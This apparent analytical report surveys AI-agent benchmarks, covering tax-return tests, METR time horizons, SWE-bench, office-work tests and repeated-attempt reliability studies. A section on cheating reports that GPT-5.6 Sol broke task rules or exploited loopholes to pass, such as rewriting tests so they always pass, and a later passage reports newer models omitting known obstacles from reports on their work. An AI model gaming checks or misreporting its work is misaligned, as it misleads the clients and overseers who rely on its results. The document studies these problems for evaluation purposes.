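The company micro1 ran a larger test of the same kind. It supplies expert-written data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing where models still need training. In its *Realm* tax benchmark, also called Prospera, an agent receives realistic W-2s, investment statements and other papers, and must produce a complete Form 1040 with all supporting schedules. It gets no hint about which forms to file. Tax professionals wrote at least 20 criteria for each return, and each criterion checks one computation on one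 line.

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 was the best of three models, with an average score of 0.37 and a pass@3 of 28%. No attempt by any model scored above 0.89. The score appears to be the share of criteria met. If so, no return was entirely correct, and a pass must require less than a perfect score.

The models met about 50% of the criteria for copying a value from a document to the right line, 40% for intermediate results such as adjusted gross income, and 23% for final amounts such as the tax or the refund. micro1 concludes that models understand the documents well enough and that long chains of calculation are the bottleneck. The figures give little support for this, because if half the copied values are wrong, most final amounts will be wrong even when every later calculation is correct. A test that gave the models corrected inputs halfway through could separate the effect of copying errors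 from that of calculation errors. Han and colleagues found that, with structured inputs, GPT-5.5's errors were concentrated in cells at the end of longer calculation chains, so both kinds of error probably contribute.

### Asking for what is missing

A client's papers may not contain everything the return needs. Conventional tax software handles this with questions, such as whether the family pays for day care or uses a car for work, but an agent has to work out what to ask.

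*TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, contains 55 invented cases for tax year 2025, each split into two parts. The agent starts with one part, an empty workbook for the return, tools for editing it and a fixed collection of IRS guidance. Only a simulated taxpayer has the other part, and it answers only the specific questions the agent asks. The agent has 30 minutes for each case.

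DAPLab first wrote the relevant tax law as 3,142 rules. Each rule sets one field on a form and lists the facts and other fields it depends on, the condition under which it applies and its official source. A certified public accountant checked every rule. Running the rules on a case produces the correct return and shows how each field follows from the taxpayer's facts. If an agent gets a field wrong, the researchers can trace the mistake to a specific rule and tax issue. The project has grown quickly since July 2026, when it was called *TaxBench* and aimed for just over 500 rules.

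DAPLab has published results for nine models, though the paper is still under review and the data is not yet public. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of returns with every key field correct, at 64%. Claude Fable 5.1 did best on the final outcome of Form 1040, with 82% correct. Since no model exceeded 64% on the stricter measure, at least 18% of Fable's returns must have had the right final outcome but at least one wrong key field, which a client who looks only at the refund would miss.

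These scores are far above micro1's, and the agents also had to ask questions. The models are several months newer and the two sets of returns differ, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the models. Some of it comes from access to the IRS guidance, which raised GPT-6 Astra's share of perfect returns by 7.3 percentage points.

The strongest models' errors cluster in a few tax issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. If this pattern held in practice, a firm could have a person check every return that claims the deduction and look less closely at the rest. Weaker models fail across many issues, so a firm using one would have to check everything.

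Agents with tools also leave things out when they research tax questions rather than prepare returns. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September 2026, has 193 questions, mostly on corporate tax. The agents can search the web, look up statutes and use a calculator. Tax experts wrote an average of about 24 checks for each answer, and a language model grades the answers. Fable 5.1 led with 78% when partly correct answers earned credit, but only 49% of its answers passed every check. GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest answers of the 18 models and passed every check on only 21% of questions. Vals AI thinks this reflects omissions more than false statements.

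### Which errors an engine or a reviewer would catch

The mistakes in these tests fall into a few types, some easier to catch than others. Using the wrong tax table is the easiest to prevent, because a tax calculation engine never makes that mistake.

Mistakes about eligibility and limits are more varied. *TaxBench* is a test from Rivet, an accounting firm with its own AI platform, and is not connected to Columbia's project. One case involves a parent who pays $15,000 for childcare and has an adjusted gross income of $28,050. Only $3,000 of the expense counts, and the credit rate at that income is 28%, so the credit is $840. Many models applied the $3,000 cap correctly but then used 20%, the rate for people with higher incomes. A current tax engine would get this right if it had the correct facts.

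Some models also use rules or amounts that don't apply to the tax year. In one of the TaxCalcBench attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash used a federal poverty level of $15,060 where the form required $14,580, and the error carried through a health insurance credit to the main return. The Finance Buff, a personal finance blog, asked four chatbots a question that involved a new deduction for charitable gifts. All four got it wrong, and three gave the same wrong amount.

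A tax engine does not catch misread documents, such as the scanned W-2. PYMNTS's *As Tax Deadline Approaches, Consumers Are Going to AI Before Filing* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which tax professionals describe frequent mistakes with less standard documents such as the K-1, which shows a partner's share of a partnership's income. In Rivet's test, agents opened the wrong return, stopped at the wrong form or took a nearby number instead of the right one. Checking amounts against the source is much quicker if the agent has recorded where each one came from.

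Sometimes a model puts an amount in the wrong place but still gets the right totals. In one TaxCalcBench case, a taxpayer had $1,222 of interest and a $1,212 penalty for withdrawing savings early. Claude Sonnet 4 reported only the $10 difference as interest, when it should have reported the full $1,222 on the interest line and deducted the penalty on a separate schedule. Adjusted gross income can be the same either way, so a check of the refund would miss the error, but the return would not match what the bank reported.

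The hardest errors to find come from questions the agent never asked. If the client paid for day care and nobody asked about it, the return still agrees with every document in the file and every calculation is right. To notice the omission, a reviewer would have to know the family or go through the questions that conventional tax software asks. Accrual says that about a quarter of the files needed for a return aren't tax documents, but items such as emails and notes, and that its first pilot was less accurate where the agent didn't have them.

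### Results from repeated attempts

There is much less evidence on whether agents get the same return right every time. Bock and colleagues ran each model and setting four times on each return, and found that pass^k fell steadily as k rose. The models were therefore inconsistent on at least some returns, but four attempts are too few to learn much about long runs of success.

Rivet publishes pass^5 results for more than 500 prompts drawn from its own client work. Most are narrower tasks than preparing a tax return, and the sample prompts require a yes, a no or a single number. The prompts cover tax knowledge, calculations and finding information in client files. Rivet considers the last kind closest to real accounting work, and on it GPT-5.5 Pro had a pass@1 of 74.5% and a pass^5 of 22.9%. Rivet presents such declines as proof that models which look capable on one attempt are unreliable in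 practice.

However, 22.9% is 74.5% raised to the fifth power, and the other pass^5 figures in Rivet's results follow the same formula to within rounding. Rivet appears to have calculated them from pass@1 instead of running five attempts. The formula gives the lowest pass^5 possible for a given pass@1, as with the even agent in the earlier comparison, so the true figure could be anywhere from 22.9% to 74.5%. Rivet may well be right that the models are unreliable, but these figures can't show it. Rivet also has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because it sells tax preparation by human accountants with AI support.

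Rivet's best anecdote suggests that chatbots make consistent errors. A client planned to leave New York before selling shares because he had got the same wrong answer in three chatbot conversations, that the state doesn't follow a federal tax exemption for the shares. Vals AI similarly found that 11 of 18 agents failed the same essential check on a question about state taxes on partnerships. By contrast, Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* reports that chatbots in a NerdWallet test gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question several times.

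Extra attempts can expose a wrong answer only when the model's answers differ. Jurayj and colleagues tried accepting an answer only if two attempts by the same model agreed. With GPT-5 and the hand-written rules, wrong answers fell from 9 to 6 out of 100, and unanswered cases rose from 5 to 10. In those six cases, both attempts gave the same wrong amount.

The way an agent works may also affect its consistency. In micro1's test, Claude Opus 4.6 usually wrote one script to compute the entire return, and its results varied little between attempts. GPT-5.4 worked in many small steps, checked its results as it went and scored higher, but its results depended more on what happened early on. Someone who can check the work might prefer GPT-5.4, while a firm that wants predictable errors might prefer Claude's single script.

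### Bookkeeping and a small business's taxes

A small business's tax return depends on its books, so an agent that did the whole job would also have to keep or repair them. DualEntry's benchmark covers separate bookkeeping tasks, such as classifying transactions, writing journal entries and reconciling accounts. The best model scored about 79% on this benchmark, according to Accrual's article.

Tests made up of separate questions understate how hard it is to keep books for a year. January's closing balances are February's opening balances, so if an agent records a $4,000 laptop as rent in January, the balance sheet stays wrong until someone corrects it. An agent that reconciles each month against the bank may not notice the error, because the payment is real and the bank balance agrees. A useful test would therefore run for many months without resetting the books and count the errors that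 remain at the end.

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including tracking down receipts on different websites and emailing people for missing invoices. The newer results make the calculations look nearly solved, at least for fairly simple personal returns. TaxLab tests some of the other work, but its simulated taxpayer answers at once and always has the facts. In real tax work, according to Accrual, wage statements arrive in February, other income forms in March and some partnership forms in August, so an agent would have to keep track of missing forms for months.

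## Tests on coding and other professional work lasting hours

Most professional work, such as a financial model, a legal memo or a new software feature, can be right in several ways, so testers have to decide what counts as success. Some run hidden tests on the agent's code, some require the result to meet every item on a list, and others ask experts whether it matches a professional's work. Partly for this reason, scores on similar-sounding tests differ widely. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons on one test of office work. On another, which made news that July, an agent with the newer GPT-5.5 completed 26% of its assignments.

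### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for long software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it, along with the human timings and the logistic curve described earlier. The people METR times are professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR first tries an agent on a small development set, where staff choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run six attempts at each task in a larger set, with limits on time and tokens. Afterwards they look for attempts that ran out of tokens or exploited a loophole. The process usually takes at least a week or two.

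METR's human timings count only successful attempts. If two engineers finish a task in six hours and a third gives up after twenty, METR lists it at six. Hard tasks may therefore look shorter than they are for a typical professional. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. If every timing were off by the same factor, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would not change. An error that grew with task length would also distort the growth rate.

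A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a two-hour job would gain more from knowing which group it belongs to than from a more precise horizon.

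Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The brackets give 95% ranges.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

The 80% horizon is between a fifth and a tenth of the 50% horizon, compared with a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is twice GPT-5.2's, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer. Curves fitted to these values predict 81% success for both models on a one-hour task. On a four-hour task, such as the login repair, they predict 66% for Opus 4.6 and 58% for GPT-5.2. This advantage is real but much smaller than a doubled horizon suggests, and someone who delegates mostly one-hour tasks would hardly notice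 a difference between the models.

In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon on that chart at four hours.

### Too few long tasks

METR warned alongside the Mythos result that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show where its ability ended.

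METR had tried to prevent this problem by adding longer tasks. The tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, as it acknowledged in a February progress report (METR, 2026). Version 1.1 of the test had increased the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

Thirty-one tasks is still a small number for estimating an agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If success falls with task length at the rate typical of METR's original data, an agent that succeeds on 60% of 12-hour tasks rather than 50% has a horizon of 19 hours rather than 12. That difference of ten percentage points is about three tasks out of 31, which could easily arise by chance from which tasks METR included.

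The new version also shows how much the choice of tasks affects estimates of shorter horizons. With the new tasks and testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Adding tasks helped make the estimates more precise. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) gave Opus 4.5 a range of 1.8 to 20.4 hours, based on the older task set. The range is now 2.7 to 10.4 hours, after METR added the new tasks and corrected the fitting. The upper end is still nearly four times the lower end, even though the model is well below the 16-hour limit.

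### Agents that cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any public model it had tested with its standard harness. Cheating means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to get a passing score. For example, an agent given the login repair might rewrite the password tests so that they always pass.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's normal rule, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

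An agent's measured success rate can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 16-hour task, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four attempts that pass by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the testers discard those four attempts. The three rates would be nearly the same on a short task that the agent can do easily, because it has little reason to cheat. The choice therefore mainly affects results on long tasks, where METR already has the least data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that discarding the cheating attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

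Discarding the attempts that involved cheating also assumes that, without cheating, the agent would have succeeded on them as often as on the others. If it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, that assumption overestimates its success. METR's normal rule can underestimate the agent's ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut may have been able to do the work properly. For someone who delegates the task, though, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures, since a repair that only appears to pass its tests is useless. Even that figure is too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

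METR could read the model's unedited reasoning, access that clients usually don't have and that makes cheating easier to detect. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, which is a reason for some caution about its independence, although the published result was not flattering to OpenAI.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November METR published a broader set of tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence about how well public models can do AI research, and warn in the rest of the title that such abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that take people much longer than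 the old ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Newsroom America also reports that METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful, which is hard to reconcile with a score above the bar, so the strongest designs were at best close to useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

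According to the same account, models continued to improve exponentially on tasks that a program can score. Developers train models heavily on coding and maths, where automatic checks can reward correct answers. Judgement is harder to reward this way. If that explains the gap, time horizons measured on automatically scored tasks will overstate what agents can do in work such as choosing a research direction. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without automatic scoring to remain hard to establish.

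### What happened to SWE-bench

For some time, SWE-bench Verified was the standard test for comparing coding agents. Its 500 tasks are real bugs that programmers have already fixed. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, it found faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests require a particular function name that isn't in the task description. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full set of 500, so an agent that fixed every bug correctly could score as low as 84%.

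OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and their solutions. A model that has memorized the original repair will also reproduce the unmentioned function name, and will pass a test that an equally good programmer who hadn't seen the repair would fail. A gain of a few points near the top of the scale may therefore come from memorization instead of better programming.

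Scale AI introduced SWE-bench Pro in 2025 to improve on earlier tests. Its tasks require longer code changes, often across several files. Some tasks come from companies' private code, and the public ones come from projects with licences that discourage commercial reuse. This lowers the risk that agents have already seen the code in training, but a licence can't guarantee that no developer trains on it, and the risk grows the longer the tasks stay public. Tests written around one programmer's repair can still reject an equally good one by someone else. Small score differences on SWE-bench Pro are also weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

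Testers can keep tasks private so that models don't see them before the test. METR does this with some of its tasks, and tests open models only through providers that agree not to keep the data. However, private tasks are harder for outsiders to check. An audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, depended on access to its tasks and tests. AI companies have also begun to measure agents on their own staff's daily work, which no model can have seen in advance.

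### Tests of office work

Tests of office work face the same problems, and usually can't use automatic tests to check results. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Mercor, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent works in a simulated office with folders of files and the usual applications, and has to find and combine the information it needs. It passes a task only if its result meets every criterion listed for that task. Mercor has published the tasks, criteria and model answers, so later models may have been trained on them, as happened with SWE-bench.

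OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, including nurses, engineers and estate agents. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and results in a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar product. Other experts in the occupation compare the agent's product with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties.

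The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Half of the projects took more than 11 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Many failures were basic, such as corrupt files, missing parts or a house that looked different from one drawing to the next.

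A fourth test, from the Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence at UC Berkeley, is the largest. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that more than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed 1,490 assignments, such as a legal filing or the design of a manufactured part. The assignments would take a person hours to weeks. An agent gets no partial credit and fails an assignment if even one file is missing.

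| Test | What counts as success | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---:|---|
| APEX-Agents | Meets every criterion | 24.0% | January 2026 |
| GDPval | Expert prefers it or calls a tie | 83.0% | March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% | October 2025 |
| Berkeley assignments | Correct and complete | 26.2% | July 2026 |

The scores come from different models, so the table doesn't show which tests are harder. It also gives little information about the best agents now. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index is six projects out of 240, and the agent that achieved it, from the company Manus, is more than a year old.

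Codex with GPT-5.5 achieved the 26.2% result. In the hardest tier of the Berkeley test, where an agent must keep track of many steps and get all of them right, the average pass rate was 2.6%. Codex passed 8.6% of the assignments in that tier, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none. One configuration used 763 million tokens, cost $630, and passed 2.9%. The researchers concluded that spending more doesn't reliably help.

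These last results probably rest on very few assignments. The percentages are consistent with a tier of 35 assignments, in which case Codex passed three and the $630 configuration passed one, a difference that could easily be luck. If the $630 covered the whole tier, it comes to only $18 per assignment, which is very little for work that can take a professional weeks. The test is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 seldom completed the hardest assignments, but much weaker evidence about whether a larger budget would have helped.

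On the 59 "easy" assignments, which the researchers considered partly within reach of current agents, the top performers passed about 30% and Codex passed 42% (25 of 59).

### How the grading method changes the score

All-or-nothing grading gives low scores even to agents that do most of the work correctly. Suppose a task has ten criteria and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one. It would average 90% with partial credit, but it would meet all ten criteria only 35% of the time. On Vals AI's tax questions, Fable 5.1's score was more than a third lower without partial credit.

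The choice of score depends on whether someone checks the work before it is used. An accountant who reviews every draft may be satisfied with a tax return that meets nine of ten criteria, if the remaining error is easy to find, but a client who files the return without checking it needs it to meet all ten.

Expert preference compares the agent's work with that of a person who may also have made mistakes. An agent can win with a flawed report if the professional's is worse, whereas both would fail against a list of criteria. Experts can also be swayed by appearance. The tax return with the wrong W-2 entry looked normal, and an expert who compared it with a correct one without checking the source documents might well call it a tie. But experts can notice problems that a list leaves out, such as a tone that would offend the client. They also often disagree with each other. In GDPval, two experts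 who judged the same two pieces of work gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

In 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects and graded the work in two ways. The model's changes passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then read the changes as a project's maintainers would, and found none that was ready to merge. The changes lacked documentation, had too few tests of their own or were hard to read. Both grades covered the same work, so the difference between them comes from the grading method alone. The sample is small, and newer models presumably do better.

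Automatic tests check less than most clients need to know. They can show that an empty password no longer opens the login page, but not whether the next developer will be able to understand the repair. They can therefore pass code that the team would send back.

### Instructions, colleagues and consequences

Tests also differ from jobs in ways that don't depend on the grading method. A fair test needs clear instructions, because an agent shouldn't fail for misreading an ambiguous request. Lee points out that in an ordinary workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals change during the project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Many jobs also depend on other people's work, whereas METR says its original tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with.

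Mistakes also have few consequences in most of these tests. An agent that deletes a client's ledger fails the task, just as it would if it submitted an empty file, though the deletion would do a real client much more harm. A review of METR's original paper on the blog emptysqua.re describes 16 factors that METR used to rate how "messy" a task is, including irreversible mistakes, limited resources and uncertainty about whether one's own actions caused a result. Messiness lowered agents' success more than people's. But METR's paper also found that agents were improving at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness may delay progress without stopping it.

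OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Opus 4.6 dates from February, but its curve on METR's tasks predicts higher success, about 70% at three hours and 60% at six. Success at OpenAI also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

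Naam considers such figures proof that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and on tasks of about nine minutes at Google. He says extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation and part from whose working time was used. METR's chart shows four hours for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, not 33 times. METR's figure is also based on how long a capable newcomer would take, and Naam himself cites an estimate that someone who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If a task takes a newcomer three hours and an OpenAI researcher twenty minutes, the two measurements may reflect the same agent ability and differ only in whose time they count.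 That could explain most of the factor of 15, but probably not all of it, since ten times is the upper limit of the estimate and the OpenAI models are newer.

For a firm, the relevant length of a task is the time it takes the person who would otherwise do it. An accountant who has known a family for ten years may finish its tax return in forty minutes because she already knows its finances. She should expect an agent to succeed on such returns less often than METR's figures for forty-minute tasks suggest, even if tax work were no harder for agents than coding.

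Most of these tests also grade the agent's work but not what it says about that work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report for its newest models, quotes a finding that these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Hidden tests would catch a faulty login repair whether or not the agent mentioned the problem, but a manager who has only the agent's summary might approve it.

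## Experiments that repeat the same task many times

How much checking an agent's work needs depends on whether it keeps failing the same tasks or could fail on any task. To find out, researchers give an agent the same task many times from the same starting state and count the successes. They have found both patterns, sometimes in two models with almost the same pass@1. But nearly all the tasks were much shorter than several hours, so the experiments are better evidence on why results vary than on how often an agent will fail a four-hour task.

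### How much a score changes from one round to the next

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the bug-fixing tasks in SWE-benchVerified. They combined three open models with two harnesses and two temperatures (the temperature sets how random a model's choice of words is), and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks.

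Most published scores come from a single round, meaning one attempt at each task. Over ten rounds, the gap between a combination's best and worst score was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A reported gain of two or three points from one round may therefore be only chance variation. At typical levels of variation, a researcher needs about nine rounds per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, and 36 rounds for a gain of one point. Even then, the result holds only for these 500 tasks.

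Results on individual tasks vary between attempts much more than the total score does, because new successes on some tasks cancel new failures on others. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, had an average success rate of 34.4% per attempt (pass@1) in one of the harnesses. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5), so 37% of tasks had mixed results. If it had had the same chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. This difference shows that it failed many of the tasks consistently.

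Devstral-2, a larger model from Mistral, was more consistent. In the harness where it did best, its pass@1 was 63.5%, and 27% of tasks had mixed results across five attempts. In the other harness, its pass@1 was about 35%, but at temperature 0 it solved about 60% of tasks at least once in five attempts. The weaker harness seems to have made the model inconsistent on many tasks that it could otherwise do dependably.

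All three models are well behind the current ones, and SWE-bench Verified has the faulty tests described earlier. The success rates are therefore of little interest now, but the causes of the variation still exist.

### Why identical attempts part ways

A model generates text one token at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "search" has a probability of 55% and "check" 40%, two attempts with the same prompt will often continue with different words.

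Attempts can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, because computers round numbers. Stored numbers have limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can change with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is processing. The resulting differences are usually harmless, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

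In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, scores varied at least as much from round to round at temperature 0 as at the usual setting. Temperature 0 also cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness, though it made almost no difference to Devstral-2 there. A client therefore can't rely on lowering the temperature to make an agent consistent, and doing so may reduce the agent's success rate.

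Tools also cause differences between attempts. A set of tests that takes 29 seconds in one attempt may run past a 30-second limit in the next, and a web search may return different pages an hour later. Bjarnason and colleagues mention timing as a possible cause but don't measure how much of the variation it explains.

Once two attempts differ by a single token, the model reads that token as part of its input, so all the later probabilities shift a little. At some point the agent makes a different tool call and gets different output. On the tax return, one attempt might open the bad scan as an image and read $21,000, while another runs it through a text-recognition tool and gets $26,000. Each attempt then continues the return with its own figure.

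Attempts at the same task start to differ early. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median first difference between two attempts came at the 5th token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Two attempts by Qwen3-32B at temperature 0, on a task from the Django web framework, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one set out a plan to search for a particular class, and the other a plan to check the source code. The first attempt searched a single file and eventually put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

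Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that small early differences grow into different strategies and outcomes, but their Django example is weak evidence that these differences affect outcomes. Almost all pairs of attempts diverge within the first 1%, including pairs that both succeed. The failed Django attempt had also found the right file, so it may have gone wrong later for an unrelated reason. A better test would copy two attempts just after they diverge, continue each many times from that point, and compare the success rates.

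### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

The best data for separating failures that repeat on every attempt from those that vary between attempts come from Thinkingbox, a test built at Microsoft and described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). It has 507 tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks things up and changes the company's records. It passes only if the final records are exactly right, with no missing or extra changes. A few tasks also require the final message to include or omit specific information.

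Eighteen models attempted every task 20 times, and the table shows five of them. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of each model's failed attempts that were on tasks it never passed.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed | Failures on never-passed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 | 62% |
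| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 | 14% |

Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks (47.5%) on all 20 attempts and never passed 106. If it had an independent 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would pass a given task 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time. It probably wouldn't have done so on any of the 507 tasks, and it would almost certainly have passed each of them at least once. Its success therefore depends mostly on which task it gets. Attempts at the same task may still be independent of one another, because the same pattern would appear if some tasks were very easy for the model and others nearly impossible.

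Li and colleagues describe the fall from 66.5% to 47.5% as a steep drop in reliability. That is harsh for Opus 5, because pass^20 cannot exceed pass@1, and 47.5% is much closer to that 66.5% limit than to 0.03%. The description better fits Kimi-K3, which passed 93.9% of tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but only 13.4% every time.

The published pass^20 for Kimi-K3 is higher, at 17.6%, because it is a plug-in estimate, the shortcut that overestimates pass^k. Li and colleagues preferred the plug-in estimate because the exact estimator hardly distinguishes the weaker models. Opus 5's published figure equals the share of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts, so it seems to come from the exact calculation. GPT-6 Astra's published figure is 46.9%, and the exact calculation gives 45.6%. It ranks second on either figure, although it is fifth on pass@1.

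Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), but a firm would have to use them differently. When Astra fails, there is a 70% chance that the task is one it never passed in 20 attempts, so a second try usually won't help. When Kimi-K3 fails, that chance is only 14%, so trying again makes sense if someone can tell which attempt worked. Astra is the better choice for a firm that can find out in advance which tasks the agent can handle.

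A task that a model fails twenty times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, and one it passes twenty times in a row could have a rate as low as 86%, so "never" and "always" are slightly too strong. A model can also fail a task repeatedly because the test is wrong. But faulty tests can't explain most of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 of those 106 at least once.

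The simulated user may have caused some of the failures that occurred in only some attempts. Its opening request is always the same, but another language model writes its later replies, and their wording varies between attempts. Li and colleagues had two models audit about 19,000 of these replies, and the models flagged 6% as contradicting the facts or adding something unsupported. When people reviewed a sample, they agreed with only about half of the flags, so errors by the simulated user are probably a minor cause. The variation in wording is realistic, since real customers with the same problem also describe it differently.

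*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of harness and model on 75 administrative workflows in healthcare, with three attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness had the highest average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1), at 28.0%. It succeeded in all three attempts (pass^3) on 18.7% of the workflows. No agent reached a pass^3 of 20%.

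In 25 of χ-Bench's tasks, the agent works for an insurer and decides whether to approve a treatment. Opus 4.6 passed 11 of these at least once and 10 of them all three times, so it got the same result every time on all but one task. In another 25 tasks, the agent is a care manager who contacts a patient, carries out an assessment and writes a care plan. Opus 4.6 passed 12 of those at least once, but only one of them all three times. The conversation with the patient may cause this variation, although the two groups of tasks also differ in other ways. Mistakes are also harder to repair in χ-Bench than in most tests, because the agent can't revise a step once it has submitted it or passed the case on.

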